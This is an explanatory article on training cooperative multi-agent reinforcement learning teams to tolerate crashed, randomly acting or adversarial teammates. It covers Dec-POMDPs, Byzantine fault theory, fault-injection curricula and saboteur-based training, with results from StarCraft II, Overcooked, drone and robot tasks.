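# Training cooperative agents to tolerate random failures and malicious teammates

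## Cooperative learning agents and the ways a teammate can fail

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. Its proposed uses include robot swarms, traffic lights, mobile sensor networks and power grids. Much of the training happens in simulation, usually with every agent working all the time. Real machines break, and an intruder may take control of one. A team trained only with working members often does badly when one stops working, and can do worse when one turns against it. To address this, some researchers train the team with members that crash, freeze or act at random, while others train it against members that have learned to make it fail. It is not obvious that either method protects a team against the failures the other targets.

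### How a team learns a shared task

Suppose, for example, that four robots on a factory floor carry parts from shelves to two assembly benches, through aisles too narrow for two robots to pass. A robot's observation is what its sensors detect in the few metres around it. At each time step, every robot takes one action: move, wait, pick up or put down. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose that action based on what it has observed so far. The team then earns a reward, such as one point for each part that reaches a bench, and every robot receives the same reward regardless of which one carried the part.

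The robots learn to maximise the discounted return, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a part that arrives ten ticks from now is worth about 35% as much as one that arrives now. Value functions estimate this return. $V$ is the expected return from a situation if everyone follows the current policies. $Q$ is the expected return if the team first takes a particular combination of actions in that situation and then follows those policies. Many learning methods estimate $Q$ from experience and shift each policy towards actions with higher values.

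The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts: $n$ agents; a set of states $S$ with a starting distribution; for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of observations $O_i$; a transition function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, the probability that the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a shared reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$; an observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations after the team has acted and reached $s'$; and a time horizon or a discount factor $\gamma$. A solution is a joint policy $\pi$, made up of one local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ per agent, where the history $h_i$ holds only agent $i$'s own past actions and observations. The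 best joint policy maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

The state is the full truth about the floor, including which robot has a dead motor. No robot sees it.

Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common arrangement, according to Amato. During training, the learning algorithm can use any information the simulator holds, including the true state, but afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. Many such methods train a critic, a value function for the whole team, and use it to correct each agent's policy, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes. QMIX, a popular alternative, has each agent estimate the values of its own actions. A mixing network then combines the values of the chosen actions with the true state into one estimate for the team.

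These estimates can become unreliable when a robot fails, because each value is a forecast that depends on what all the robots do. Leaving a part at the junction has a high value only because another robot normally comes to fetch it. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that joint value networks learn on the assumption that every agent takes its best action, so they predict the team's reward poorly once one agent does something else.

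### Why joint training breeds dependence

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) isolates the problem in a toy game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they earn a point if they choose the same one. A pair that trains together settles on one lever and scores every time, but two players from different pairs match only about once in ten tries. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, strangers would do best to choose it, since it is the only one that stands out. Joint training steers players away from that lever because a familiar pair can earn a full point with another.

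The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Hu and colleagues trained agents that scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with partners from separate training runs, some of which used a different network design. The agents had invented private codes. In one case, an agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in hand, but a new partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. The researchers then shuffled the colours independently for each player during training, so that agents could not base codes on particular colours. The score with unfamiliar partners rose to 15.32 and the score with the usual partner hardly changed, which shows that playing well did not require such heavy dependence on a familiar partner.

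Private codes are only one reason agents fail with new partners. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which two cooks share a kitchen to study how much of the failure comes from clashing conventions and how much from situations the agents have never met. In one layout, agents scored 163 with their own partner and 59 with others. The team then recorded the states that arose when mismatched agents played together and started training episodes from those states, while each agent still trained only with its usual partner. The score with others rose to 140, so most of that gap came from unfamiliar states. This result is relevant to broken teammates because a robot that stalls in an aisle also puts its teammates in situations that ordinary training never produced.

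The strength of this dependence varies a good deal. In the smallest kitchen, Gessler and colleagues found almost none (259 against 257). In the same layout, Luo and Li's *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) found much more. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method with a centralised critic, scored 18.49 with their own partner and an average of 2.99 with ten unfamiliar ones. With those ten, the agents did worse after training than before it, and they collided or blocked each other more often. The two experiments differ in training and in the choice of strangers, so their scores are not directly comparable. Driving is a clear exception. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with their own partners. Gessler and colleagues attribute their result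 in the smallest kitchen to the small number of strategies that score well there, and something similar may be true of driving.

The unfamiliar teammates above were all competent. *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tests a teammate that stops working. Two agents on a 10 by 10 grid had to touch two buttons within 20 steps, and each observed only its own position. After ordinary training with QMIX, each agent went to the nearer button, which is the quickest plan for two. When one agent froze at the start, the other touched its own button and then wandered until time ran out. It could not see that its partner had stopped. The game ends as soon as both buttons are down, so the agent could have taken the game continuing as a clue that its partner had failed, but training without failures had given it no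 reason to learn this.

Lin and colleagues measured the damage in StarCraft II, a battle game, with a team of five units that won 99.8% of its games. When one unit acted at random, the team won 3.4%. When a learned policy chose that unit's actions to minimise the team's reward, the team won none. Random actions had already brought the win rate close to zero, so it barely shows how much worse deliberate harm is. The average reward separates the two a little better, falling from 20.00 to 11.10 with random actions and to 9.39 with the learned policy. The sides were also evenly matched, with two Stalkers and three Zealots each, so losing one unit in five would hurt a team however it had trained.

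### Kinds of failure

On the factory floor, a robot can fail in at least five ways, here in rough order of severity:

1. Crash or dropout. The robot stops for good, or leaves the floor. Its share of the work remains undone.
2. Freezing or a stuck action. The robot stays and repeats one action: it stands in the aisle, or drives against the same shelf for the rest of the shift.
3. Random action. The robot keeps moving, but its moves have nothing to do with the task. Colleagues cannot predict where it will be.
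4. Intermittent fault. The robot works, fails and works again. Colleagues can neither count on it nor write it off.
5. Saboteur. The robot takes the actions that minimise the team's reward, which may mean that it behaves well until somebody depends on it.

The order reflects how much harm each kind makes possible, but a particular case can easily be an exception. A robot that freezes and blocks the only aisle may harm the team more than one that wanders at random and eventually gets out of the way. Usage also differs from paper to paper. Zhao and colleagues call an agent "crashed" if it either stands still or acts at random, which covers two of the kinds above.

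Failures vary independently in who fails, when, how the failed member behaves, and whether the others know. A robot that freezes on an empty floor is a nuisance, but the same freeze is a disaster if the robot has just entered the doorway with the last part. It also matters whether a red light comes on to warn the others. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) makes this distinction for computer systems in general, separating failures that trigger a warning from failures that do not.

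Two experimental designs show how the four combine. Zhao and colleagues let each agent fail with the same probability at the start of an episode (one complete run of the task), so several may fail at once. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, allow one faulty agent per episode and let it do as much harm as it can. In both designs the failure lasts for the whole episode and nobody tells the healthy agents who has failed, though in Li and colleagues' design they form beliefs about who it is. A difference in results between the designs could come from the number of failures as much as from their nature.

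### Crash failures and Byzantine failures

Li and colleagues borrow the word "Byzantine" from distributed computing, in which computers work together by exchanging messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined generals around a besieged city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. A traitor may do anything, including sending "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another. If one of three generals is a traitor, no procedure that relies on unsigned messages can guarantee that the two loyal generals agree. A crash failure is far milder because the machine follows its instructions correctly until it stops.

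Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) showed in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that, under partial synchrony, agreement despite $f$ failures takes at least $2f+1$ machines if the failures are crashes and $3f+1$ if they are Byzantine. Partial synchrony means that there is a limit on how long messages take, but either nobody knows the limit or it holds only from some unknown moment on. A silent machine may therefore have crashed or may only be slow.

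If up to $f$ of $n$ machines may be dead, a machine cannot wait for more than $n-f$ answers, including its own. Two machines may decide from different sets of answers but must still reach the same decision, so the sets have to overlap. Two sets of $n-f$ machines share at least $n-2f$. If machines only crash, one shared machine is enough because whatever it reported was true, so the smallest possible $n$ is $2f+1$. If failures are Byzantine, up to $f$ of the shared machines may have sent the two deciding machines different answers. The overlap must then contain at least $f+1$ machines, which raises the smallest possible $n$ to $3f+1$.

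Tolerating one crashed machine takes three machines in total, and tolerating one that lies takes four. With three machines, each can decide after two answers, because any two pairs share a machine. This fails if the shared machine lies. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives an example with machines A, B and C. B sends A the value 1 and sends C the value 0, while the network delays all messages between A and C. A cannot distinguish this from a crash of C, so it decides on 1, and C decides on 0 for the same reason. With four machines, each waits for three answers. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, and at most one of those lies, so at least one shared machine is honest. Tolerating two failures takes five machines if they are crashes and seven if the machines lie. With five machines, each waits for three answers, and any two sets of three share at least one machine. With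 seven, each waits for five answers, and any two sets of five share at least three machines, of which at most two lie.

This theorem applies to agreement protocols, in which machines must all settle on one value under rules that a designer wrote down and proved correct. It does not carry over to learned policies. The factory robots need to deliver parts, which they can do without agreeing on anything. Two healthy robots may manage well beside a third that has crashed if they can carry its load, while a hundred may achieve nothing because one has parked in the loading door. Having seven robots therefore does not guarantee safety from two saboteurs, even though seven is $3 \times 2 + 1$. Even for protocols, the thresholds depend on the assumptions. Dwork and colleagues note that protocols can cope with any number of crashes if a known limit on delays always holds, but that no protocol is sure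 to survive even one crash if delays have no limit.

The idea that a defence depends on what a failed member might do does carry over. Lamport and colleagues concluded that protection against arbitrary failure inherently takes a lot of resources, and that the only way to reduce them is to assume something about the kind of failure. Training with random faults makes such an assumption. Training against a saboteur assumes much less, and prepares the team for the worst a member can do rather than for the average fault.

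### Behaviour and cause

An attack can cause an ordinary crash, and an accident can cause worst-case behaviour. If an intruder cuts a robot's power, the effect on the team is the same as that of an accidental crash. Avižienis and colleagues separate the cause of a failure from its form for this sort of reason, and they list halting a service among the goals of malicious faults. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty component that puts a marginal voltage on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The fault is accidental, but the processors receive conflicting information, as they would from a traitor. Similarly, a robot with a badly calibrated sensor might stop in the doorway every time a loaded teammate approaches, and do as much damage there as a saboteur.

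It is therefore more useful to distinguish failures by behaviour than by cause. A random fault produces actions unrelated to what would hurt the team, whereas a saboteur chooses actions that do hurt it. Li and colleagues count both as Byzantine failures, whether a malfunction or an attacker is responsible, and healthy teammates face the same actions in either case.

The difference between random failure and malice matters even for a task as small as signing a message. Lamport and colleagues wanted signatures that a faulty processor could not forge. They found that multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by some large number $P$ is enough against random malfunction, because a processor that produces signatures at random will hit the right one about once in $P$ attempts. If the processor is controlled by someone who wants to forge the signature,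 preventing forgery becomes a problem in cryptography.

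## Training with teammates that fail at random

To train a team to tolerate random failures, the designer changes the simulator so that in some episodes an agent stops, repeats one action or acts at random while its teammates keep learning. Most of the learning algorithm stays the same. The designer must still decide how often agents fail, which ones fail and when, and what the algorithm should do with the steps in which a failed agent took part.

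### The training loop

For the four factory robots, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. Draw a fault. The simulator decides at random whether a robot fails, which one, and from which time step.
2. Ask each robot's policy for an action, as usual.
3. Override the failed robot's action. The simulator substitutes no action, the same action over and over, or an action drawn uniformly from everything the robot can do.
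4. Advance the simulation with the actions the robots really took, and give the team its reward.
5. Store the step (observations, actions, reward and next observations) in the replay memory, a large store of past experience. Some programs also store a flag for each robot that records whether it was working.
6. Draw a batch of steps from the memory, and use it to update the value estimates and the policies.

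Published designs differ most in how they choose which agents fail and when. Zhao and colleagues toss a biased coin for each agent at the start of the episode to decide whether it fails. In *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024) pick a random agent to fail at a random time step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) give every working drone the same small probability of failing permanently after each step.

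Whatever the design, the team now maximises an average over faults:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{f\sim D}\big[J(\pi,f)\big].$$

Here $f$ is a fault pattern (which robots fail, when and how, including the case where none fail), and $D$ is the distribution the simulator draws it from. Suppose a shortcut earns the robots one extra point when they all work and loses them ten when any has failed. If 5% of episodes contain a failure, the shortcut changes the score by $0.95 - 0.50 = +0.45$ points on average, and the robots should learn to take it. If 10% do, the average change is $0.90 - 1.00 = -0.10$ points, and they should learn to avoid it. So the fault rate used in training determines how much fault-free performance the robots should give up for safety.

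### Credit for failed members and for survivors

Many algorithms adjust a policy by making an action more likely if the team did better than expected after it. This update is wrong for a failed robot, because its policy did not choose the action. If robot 3 freezes and the other three happen to do better than expected, the update makes robot 3's policy more likely to choose standing still. The robots often share one neural network, in which case the update also makes the working robots more likely to stand still.

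The usual remedy is a mask, which keeps a failed agent's steps out of the training loss. Let $W$ be the set of all pairs of an agent $j$ and a step $t$ in which that agent was still working, and let $\ell_j(t)$ be the agent's loss at that step. Lamenza and colleagues average over these pairs alone:

$$L = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{(j,t)\in W} \ell_j(t).$$

The failed agent receives no gradient. Shi and colleagues leave failed agents out in a similar way, with a status flag.

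Q-learning methods such as QMIX handle failures during training better, because they can learn from actions that the policy would not have chosen. But their value estimates assume that every agent will take its best action at the next step, so they tend to be too high in episodes with a failure. Zhao and colleagues train with QMIX and describe no correction for this.

A mask does not determine how much credit an agent should get for its last actions before it failed. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng et al., 2021) calls this problem posthumous credit assignment. In one of the paper's games, one of five agents has to run into a dragon, which removes both from the game and leaves behind the key that the others need to escape. PPO, a standard training method, here gave an agent no credit for rewards that came after its removal. Agents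 trained with it learned to avoid the dragon, and they escaped about half the time, when one of them ran into it by accident.

An older solution keeps the removed agent in the data as a dummy, in an "absorbing state", until the episode ends. This uses memory and computation on agents that no longer do anything, and it makes the value function harder to learn. Cohen and colleagues instead built a critic that takes input only from the agents still present, and that gives a removed agent credit for what the survivors later achieve. In the two games where agents appear or disappear, it learned considerably faster than a version with dummies, though that version eventually caught up.

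Posthumous credit is a less pressing problem when agents fail at random than when they sacrifice themselves deliberately. In Lamenza and colleagues' design, a drone that fails gets the reward of its final step and nothing from later ones. A failure probability of $p$ per step therefore roughly lowers the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-p)$. With $p = 0.002$, the highest rate they trained with, a discount factor of 0.99 would become 0.988. They saw no sign that posthumous credit was a practical problem in their task.

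Survivors can also get the wrong credit for their actions. Suppose robot A can stay at its own bench or try to serve both. Staying is worth 10 points if robot B is working and 2 if B is dead, while serving both is worth 8 and 6. If A picks each equally often and B is dead half the time, the average is 6.5. When B is dead, serving both benches scores half a point below that average, so the update discourages it even though it is the better choice. Compared with 4, the average when B is dead, the same choice is 2 points better. These errors cancel over many episodes, but they add noise to learning.

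Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build this comparison into the critic. Given the history $h$, the joint action $a$ and the event $e$ (who left or arrived), the credit is

$$A(h,a,e) = Q(h,a,e) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(h,a',e)\big].$$

Subtracting the term removes the effect of the departure itself but leaves the extra value an action has because somebody left, such as A's move to cover both benches. In a navigation task where weak agents replaced strong ones, a version that gave this extra value half weight scored −38.3 at the highest replacement rate, against −39.3 for MAPPO. Leaving the extra value out gave −41.4. Averaged over all replacement rates, the method and MAPPO were nearly equal (−32.1 and −32.2). The benefit is therefore small and appears only when members change often.

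### A coach that sets the fault rate

Zhao and colleagues add the fault rate to the Dec-POMDP as a parameter, $\alpha$, and call the result a Crashed Dec-POMDP. A rule in the training program, called the "coach", sets $\alpha$ before each episode and takes no part in the task itself. Zhao and colleagues compare three such rules.

The simplest keeps $\alpha$ fixed. A second, called curriculum learning, starts at zero and raises $\alpha$ by the same amount every episode. The third adapts to the team's performance $e_t$:

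$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \rho\,\big(\mathbb{1}[e_t \ge \beta] - \alpha_t\big).$$

The bracketed indicator is 1 if the team reached the threshold $\beta$ and 0 otherwise. With $\rho = 0.003$ and a current fault rate of 5%, reaching the threshold raises the rate by 0.285 percentage points, and missing it lowers the rate by 0.015 percentage points. The fault rate $\alpha$ is thus a running average of how often the team has recently reached the threshold, so for a team that succeeds in 30% of episodes, it would settle at about 30%.

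When each agent's crash is drawn independently, several agents sometimes crash in the same episode. With eight agents and a fault rate $\alpha$ of 10%, about 19% of episodes have two or more crashes. The adaptive coach therefore uses a re-sampling strategy that discards any draw with more than $n\alpha$ crashed agents, on the grounds that such episodes are too hard to learn from. It keeps draws with fewer crashes so that the team does not forget the easier cases. Taken literally, the cap would rule out even a single crash among eight agents when $\alpha$ is below 12.5%, and the paper gives no rounding rule.

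A team trained with plain QMIX had failed on the small two-button grid when one agent froze. On the same grid, the coached agent pressed its own button and then walked to the other. It did not need to know whether its partner had frozen, because if the partner was working, the game would end before the extra walk did any harm.

The larger test used four StarCraft II maps, with crashed units acting at random. Zhao and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each trained team over 128 games. These are the average win rates, in per cent, when each unit had a 10% chance of crashing:

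| Map | No faults in training | Fixed rate of 10% | Curriculum | Adaptive, no re-sampling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 56.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.2 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 43.6 | 48.1 | 48.0 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 71.6 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 78.6 | 81.1 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 68.6 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

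The adaptive coach performs best on every map, but on the last map it beats ordinary training by less than three points, and the standard deviation across runs there is 12.2.

Some of the gain has little to do with tolerating faults. On the first map, at a fault rate of 1%, the adaptive coach raised the win rate from 67.0% to 88.6%. With three units, about 97% of those games contain no crash, so nearly all of the improvement must come from better play by a full team. Zhao and colleagues plausibly suggest that once a simple strategy wins most games, agents gain little by looking for another, and that crashes make the simple strategy fail more often. On the last map, ordinary training produced Stalkers that just kept shooting, while the coached Stalkers split up. Some lured the short-range Zealots away by alternately attacking and stepping back, and the rest concentrated on the enemy Stalkers.

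Training with rare faults can also reduce performance. With eight Marines, training at a fixed fault rate of 1% lowered the win rate from 94.1% to 86.9% when the test fault rate was 1%, and from 71.6% to 65.6% when it was 10%. The researchers suspect that rare crashes act as noise on a map where ordinary training already works well.

The evidence for training with crashes is better than the evidence that the coach needs to adapt the crash rate. Zhao and colleagues chose $\beta$ and $\rho$ by searching over four values of each, and they report results for seven of the combinations on the first map. At a test rate of 10%, these seven win between 65.0% and 79.2% of games, and only two beat the 74.8% achieved with a fixed rate.

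### Rebalancing the replay memory

In Zhao and colleagues' design, a crashed agent is crashed from the first step. Shi and colleagues let agents fail partway through an episode, which unbalances the replay memory. Every episode starts with a healthy team behaving in much the same way, then diverges depending on which agent failed and when. The memory therefore holds many near-copies of the healthy opening but only a few examples of each situation after a fault. If the algorithm samples all steps equally often, it spends much of its training on what the team has already learned.

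They studied complete breakdowns, in which an agent can no longer move, sense or communicate. Their software can also restrict a failed agent's actions or add noise to its observations, but the experiments vary the consequences of a breakdown more than its type. In the basic chase, three agents pursue a fleeing target while staying within radio range of one another. In the "abandonment" task, the survivors should ignore the failed agent and carry on. In "recovery", if agent 3 fails, agent 2 must go back and touch it to collect its resources before the chase resumes. In "navigation", two survivors must divide two landmarks between them. In "patrol", the survivors must switch from patrolling to hunting the enemy that disabled their teammate. A team trained without faults completed the basic chase in 87.2% of episodes, but in only 38.2% when agent 2 failed at step 5.

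Their correction extends prioritised experience replay, an existing technique that ranks stored steps by how large the training loss on them is. The probability of sampling step $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{p_k^{\,\eta}}{\sum_m p_m^{\,\eta}}, \qquad p_k = \frac{1}{\operatorname{rank}(k)}.$$

The algorithm draws all steps equally often when $\eta = 0$, and draws the top-ranked step ten times as often as the tenth when $\eta = 1$. Sampling by rank over-represents difficult steps, so the update gives them less weight, and this correction reaches full strength by the end of training. The critics share one ranking, but each agent's policy has its own, since a step can be easy for one network and hard for another. Each agent's ranking leaves out the steps after that agent has failed.

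On the patrol task, the team learned no effective strategy without prioritised sampling and did much better with it. For the first 40,000 episodes, the method drew steps from before and after the fault about as often as uniform sampling would. Later, once the healthy phase had become routine, it drew almost 30% more of the steps after the fault. It also drew more heavily on late steps from the healthy phase. Shi and colleagues interpret this as preparation for the coming fault, though these steps are also rarer, because an episode contains them only if its fault comes late.

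The method's other component is attention, which lets a network give less weight to what it receives about a failed member. Removing attention from either the critic or the policies lowered performance in most tests. Attention in the critic alone did fairly well on the abandonment task. Attention in the policies alone did better on recovery than on abandonment, which fits the fact that survivors have to reassign roles in the recovery task. Shi and colleagues ran these ablations without prioritised sampling and tested the sampling only on the patrol task, so it is unknown how much each component adds on the same task.

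A more obvious design keeps separate memories and critics for the healthy phase and for each possible fault. It beat their method only on recovery when agent 2 failed, and it needs another critic for every member that might fail. The timing of the fault had fairly little effect on the trained team's completion rate. The team completed 78.9% of episodes when the fault came at step 5, 77.0% at step 10, 84.6% at step 25, and 84.1% with no fault.

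### Failures during one stretch of training

Faults can also occur in one long block during training. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2024), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Resilient Swarms Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used QMIX to train six agents to cut down trees, some of which need several agents at once. In one version, an agent acted at random from step 800,000 to step 1,000,000 of the two million training steps, then recovered. In testing, this team did as well as a normally trained team when all agents worked properly, and better when one agent acted at random.

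With two failures the benefit disappeared. A team that had trained with two random agents lost a great deal of reward when two failed in testing, apparently even more than a team that had never seen a failure. Pina and colleagues suggest that two failures confuse the agents as they learn the task. But this team also trained with failed members for far longer, from step 800,000 to step 1,500,000, and had only half a million steps left to train as a full team, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of failures from that of their duration. The result also depends on how many trees four healthy agents can cut, because they cannot cut a tree that needs six, however they are trained.

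They then replaced QMIX with independent learners, each of which estimates only the value of its own actions. The training reward no longer dropped sharply when members failed, but it was far lower throughout, so there may have been less teamwork for the failures to disrupt.

In a follow-up, *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction*, Pina and De Silva (2025) tested whether messages help, using four agents and twelve trees. In half of the teams, each agent broadcast a message of ten numbers, which a neural network computed from the agent's observation. Agent 1 began to act at random at step 500,000, and either recovered at step 800,000 or never did.

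Every team's reward dropped abruptly when agent 1 malfunctioned. If the agent later recovered, the teams with messages regained their performance faster. If it didn't, no team recovered, though those with messages did slightly better. Pina and De Silva think the broken agent's messages probably confused the others, and they found that its messages looked different from everyone else's. This is weak evidence that communication spreads the fault, because teams without messages got stuck too. The malfunction also changed only the agent's actions. Its messages still described what it saw, which differed because it had wandered away from the group. The three healthy agents also couldn't earn some of the lost reward on their own, because each tree took between one and four agents to fell. They could fell the largest trees only when the broken agent happened to wander in.

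In another test, Pina and De Silva scrambled the messages with the inverse discrete cosine transform. The team still learned the task if agent 1 recovered. However, this transform is fixed and loses no information, so agents that are still learning can get used to it as they would to a new code. Random noise, or messages from an agent that lies, would be a harder test.

### Members that drop out for good

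Lamenza and colleagues question whether training needs to include faults. Their drones fly over sensors on the ground and collect data from them. Each training episode starts with between one and eight drones and up to 36 sensors. If losing a drone only turns a team of five into a team of four, a dropout should not be a new situation, because the drones have already trained in teams of four.

They trained one policy without failures, one with a failure probability of 0.0005 per drone per step, and one with 0.002. At the highest rate, a drone has an 18% chance of failing within 100 steps. The policy trained without failures completed 99.60% of missions when nothing failed and 99.66% at the highest rate. Neither of the other policies did consistently better. When nothing failed in testing, missions took an average of 31.2 seconds with the policy trained without failures, 36.2 seconds with the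 one trained at 0.0005, and 32.9 seconds with the one trained at 0.002. Each policy comes from a single training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

A harsher test compared two policies trained without failures, one always starting with five drones and the other with varying numbers. In the test, both started with five drones, and the failure probability rose as high as 1, at which all but one of the drones fail after the first step. The success rate of the policy trained with five drones fell sharply, while that of the other stayed high.

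Each drone adds one record to the memory at every step, so small teams are underrepresented if all team sizes are equally common. This is another form of the imbalance that Shi and colleagues found. Lamenza and colleagues corrected it by making the probability of starting an episode with $N$ drones proportional to $1/N$. Success rose by 3 percentage points on average, and by 9.7 points for a lone drone.

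The result depends on how the drones fail. A failed drone immediately disappears from the other drones' observations, it does not get in their way, and any of them can do its work. A robot that freezes in a factory aisle stays there, and the other robots may not detect that it has failed. If it was one of four, the remaining three have to work around a blocked aisle, which an ordinary team of three would not. Varying the team size is an easy substitute for fault injection when members are interchangeable and the others all notice a dropout, but it does not prepare them for a member that stays and misbehaves.

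### What this training assumes

Training of this kind assumes that the designer knows roughly what faults to expect. The team trains only on failures drawn from the distribution $D$, and it can perform badly when the real failures differ. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments, in which robustness did not carry over reliably between kinds of disturbance, or between disturbances to one agent and to all of them.

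Most designs also assume that few members fail at once. Shi and colleagues break one agent out of three, and the adaptive coach throws out episodes with many crashes. Drawing each agent's failure independently makes multiple failures rare anyway. If each of the four factory robots has a 5% chance of failing in an episode, all four fail together about once in 160,000 episodes. But real robots that charged overnight from the same faulty supply might all stop within minutes of each other.

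A third assumption is that faults don't depend on the state of the task. Shi and colleagues' formal model lets the probability of a fault depend on the state, but in training they assign faults at random. Thakur and Singhal's credit rule relies on a weaker assumption, that a departure may depend on the situation but isn't caused by the agents' latest actions. If one robot rams another and breaks it, the rule gives the first robot less blame than it deserves.

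Because failures are independent of what the team is doing, they also seldom happen at the worst moments in training. Suppose a robot spends 1% of its time in the doorway with the last part, and breaks down with a probability of 0.0005 per step. In a million steps of normal operation, it would break down about 500 times, but only about five of those would be in the doorway. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a learning algorithm to choose when a member fails. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) supports the concern with results on corrupted observations. Vehicles trained with random sensor faults coped poorly when a learned opponent picked the faults to suit the traffic around them.

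## Training against teammates that try to make the team fail

The other approach adds an adversary to the team during training. A second learner controls one member's actions and receives the negative of the team's reward, so it learns to make the team fail. The other members learn to get as much reward as they can despite its actions. The designer does not have to list the harmful failures in advance, because the adversary searches for them.

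### What one compromised unit did

Lin and colleagues used such a search to learn a policy for one unit in a StarCraft II team, and the team then won no games. They also tried an attack that needs less computation, in which the unit takes whichever action has the lowest value according to its own value network. This cut the average reward from 20.00 to 10.52, while the learned policy cut it to 9.39. Under the simpler attack, the unit walked out of the enemy's sight and was still hiding when the rest of its team had died. Under the learned policy, the unit also hid, but once its team was nearly beaten it walked to the enemy and got itself killed. At times it also lured some of its teammates.

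An attacker can do almost as much damage without controlling the unit. In a second experiment, the unit kept its normal policy, and the attacker altered the unit's observations just enough to make it choose the saboteur's actions. Each observation had 96 features ranging from −1 to 1, and the changes totalled 8.3 on average. The win rate fell from 98.9% to zero and the reward fell to 9.4. Lin and colleagues suggested that centralised training should treat every agent as a potential adversary, so that the others learn to react to hostile actions.

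### The objective and the training loop

Suppose that one of the four factory robots, robot $i$, is compromised. If the other three have finished learning, they are simply part of the saboteur's environment, and it can learn by ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. The result is a best-response attacker, like the one Lin and colleagues used. To train the team as well, the designer adds a second optimisation around the saboteur's:

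$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[J(\pi_{-i},\sigma_i)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the policies of the loyal robots, $\sigma_i$ is the saboteur's policy for robot $i$, and the average runs over which robot is compromised. The distribution of random faults stays the same however the team plays, but $\sigma$ changes whenever the team learns to counter it.

The training loop is much like the one for random faults, except that a learned policy chooses the compromised robot's actions and the algorithm updates two sets of policies, one to raise the team's reward and the other to lower it.

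The negative of the team's reward can be a poor guide for the saboteur. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CuDA2*, added "traitors" to a StarCraft team whose policies no longer changed. The traitors could not attack their teammates and could only get in their way. They learned slowly, because it is hard to trace a lost battle back to a collision. Chen and colleagues therefore gave them a bonus for pushing the team into unfamiliar states. If $\Phi(s)$ measures how unfamiliar state $s$ is, the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

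$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Because $\Phi$ is set to zero at the end of an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The traitor's actions don't affect this total, so the bonus can speed up learning without changing the traitor's optimal policy.

### Weak, stale and unbeatable saboteurs

A team learns little from a weak saboteur, because the team can carry on much as before, and hardly more from a saboteur that never changes its strategy. Suppose the saboteur has learned to block the north aisle, and the other robots respond by using the south aisle. If the saboteur keeps blocking the north aisle, the team practises using the south aisle for the rest of training and doesn't learn to cope with a robot that blocks the south aisle.

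*Learning to Contest* (2026) offers some evidence that the bad teammate needs to keep learning while the team trains. Its bad teammate is a free-rider that tries to get more for itself, which is a milder aim than making the team fail. After training, a new free-rider learned to exploit each team. On a scale where values near 1 mean that free-riding brings little benefit, the new free-rider scored 1.8 to 2.2 against teams that had trained with an unchanging free-rider, and about 1.2 to 1.5 against teams that had trained with a learning one. Training with one learning free-rider, four, or a league of them made no clear difference.

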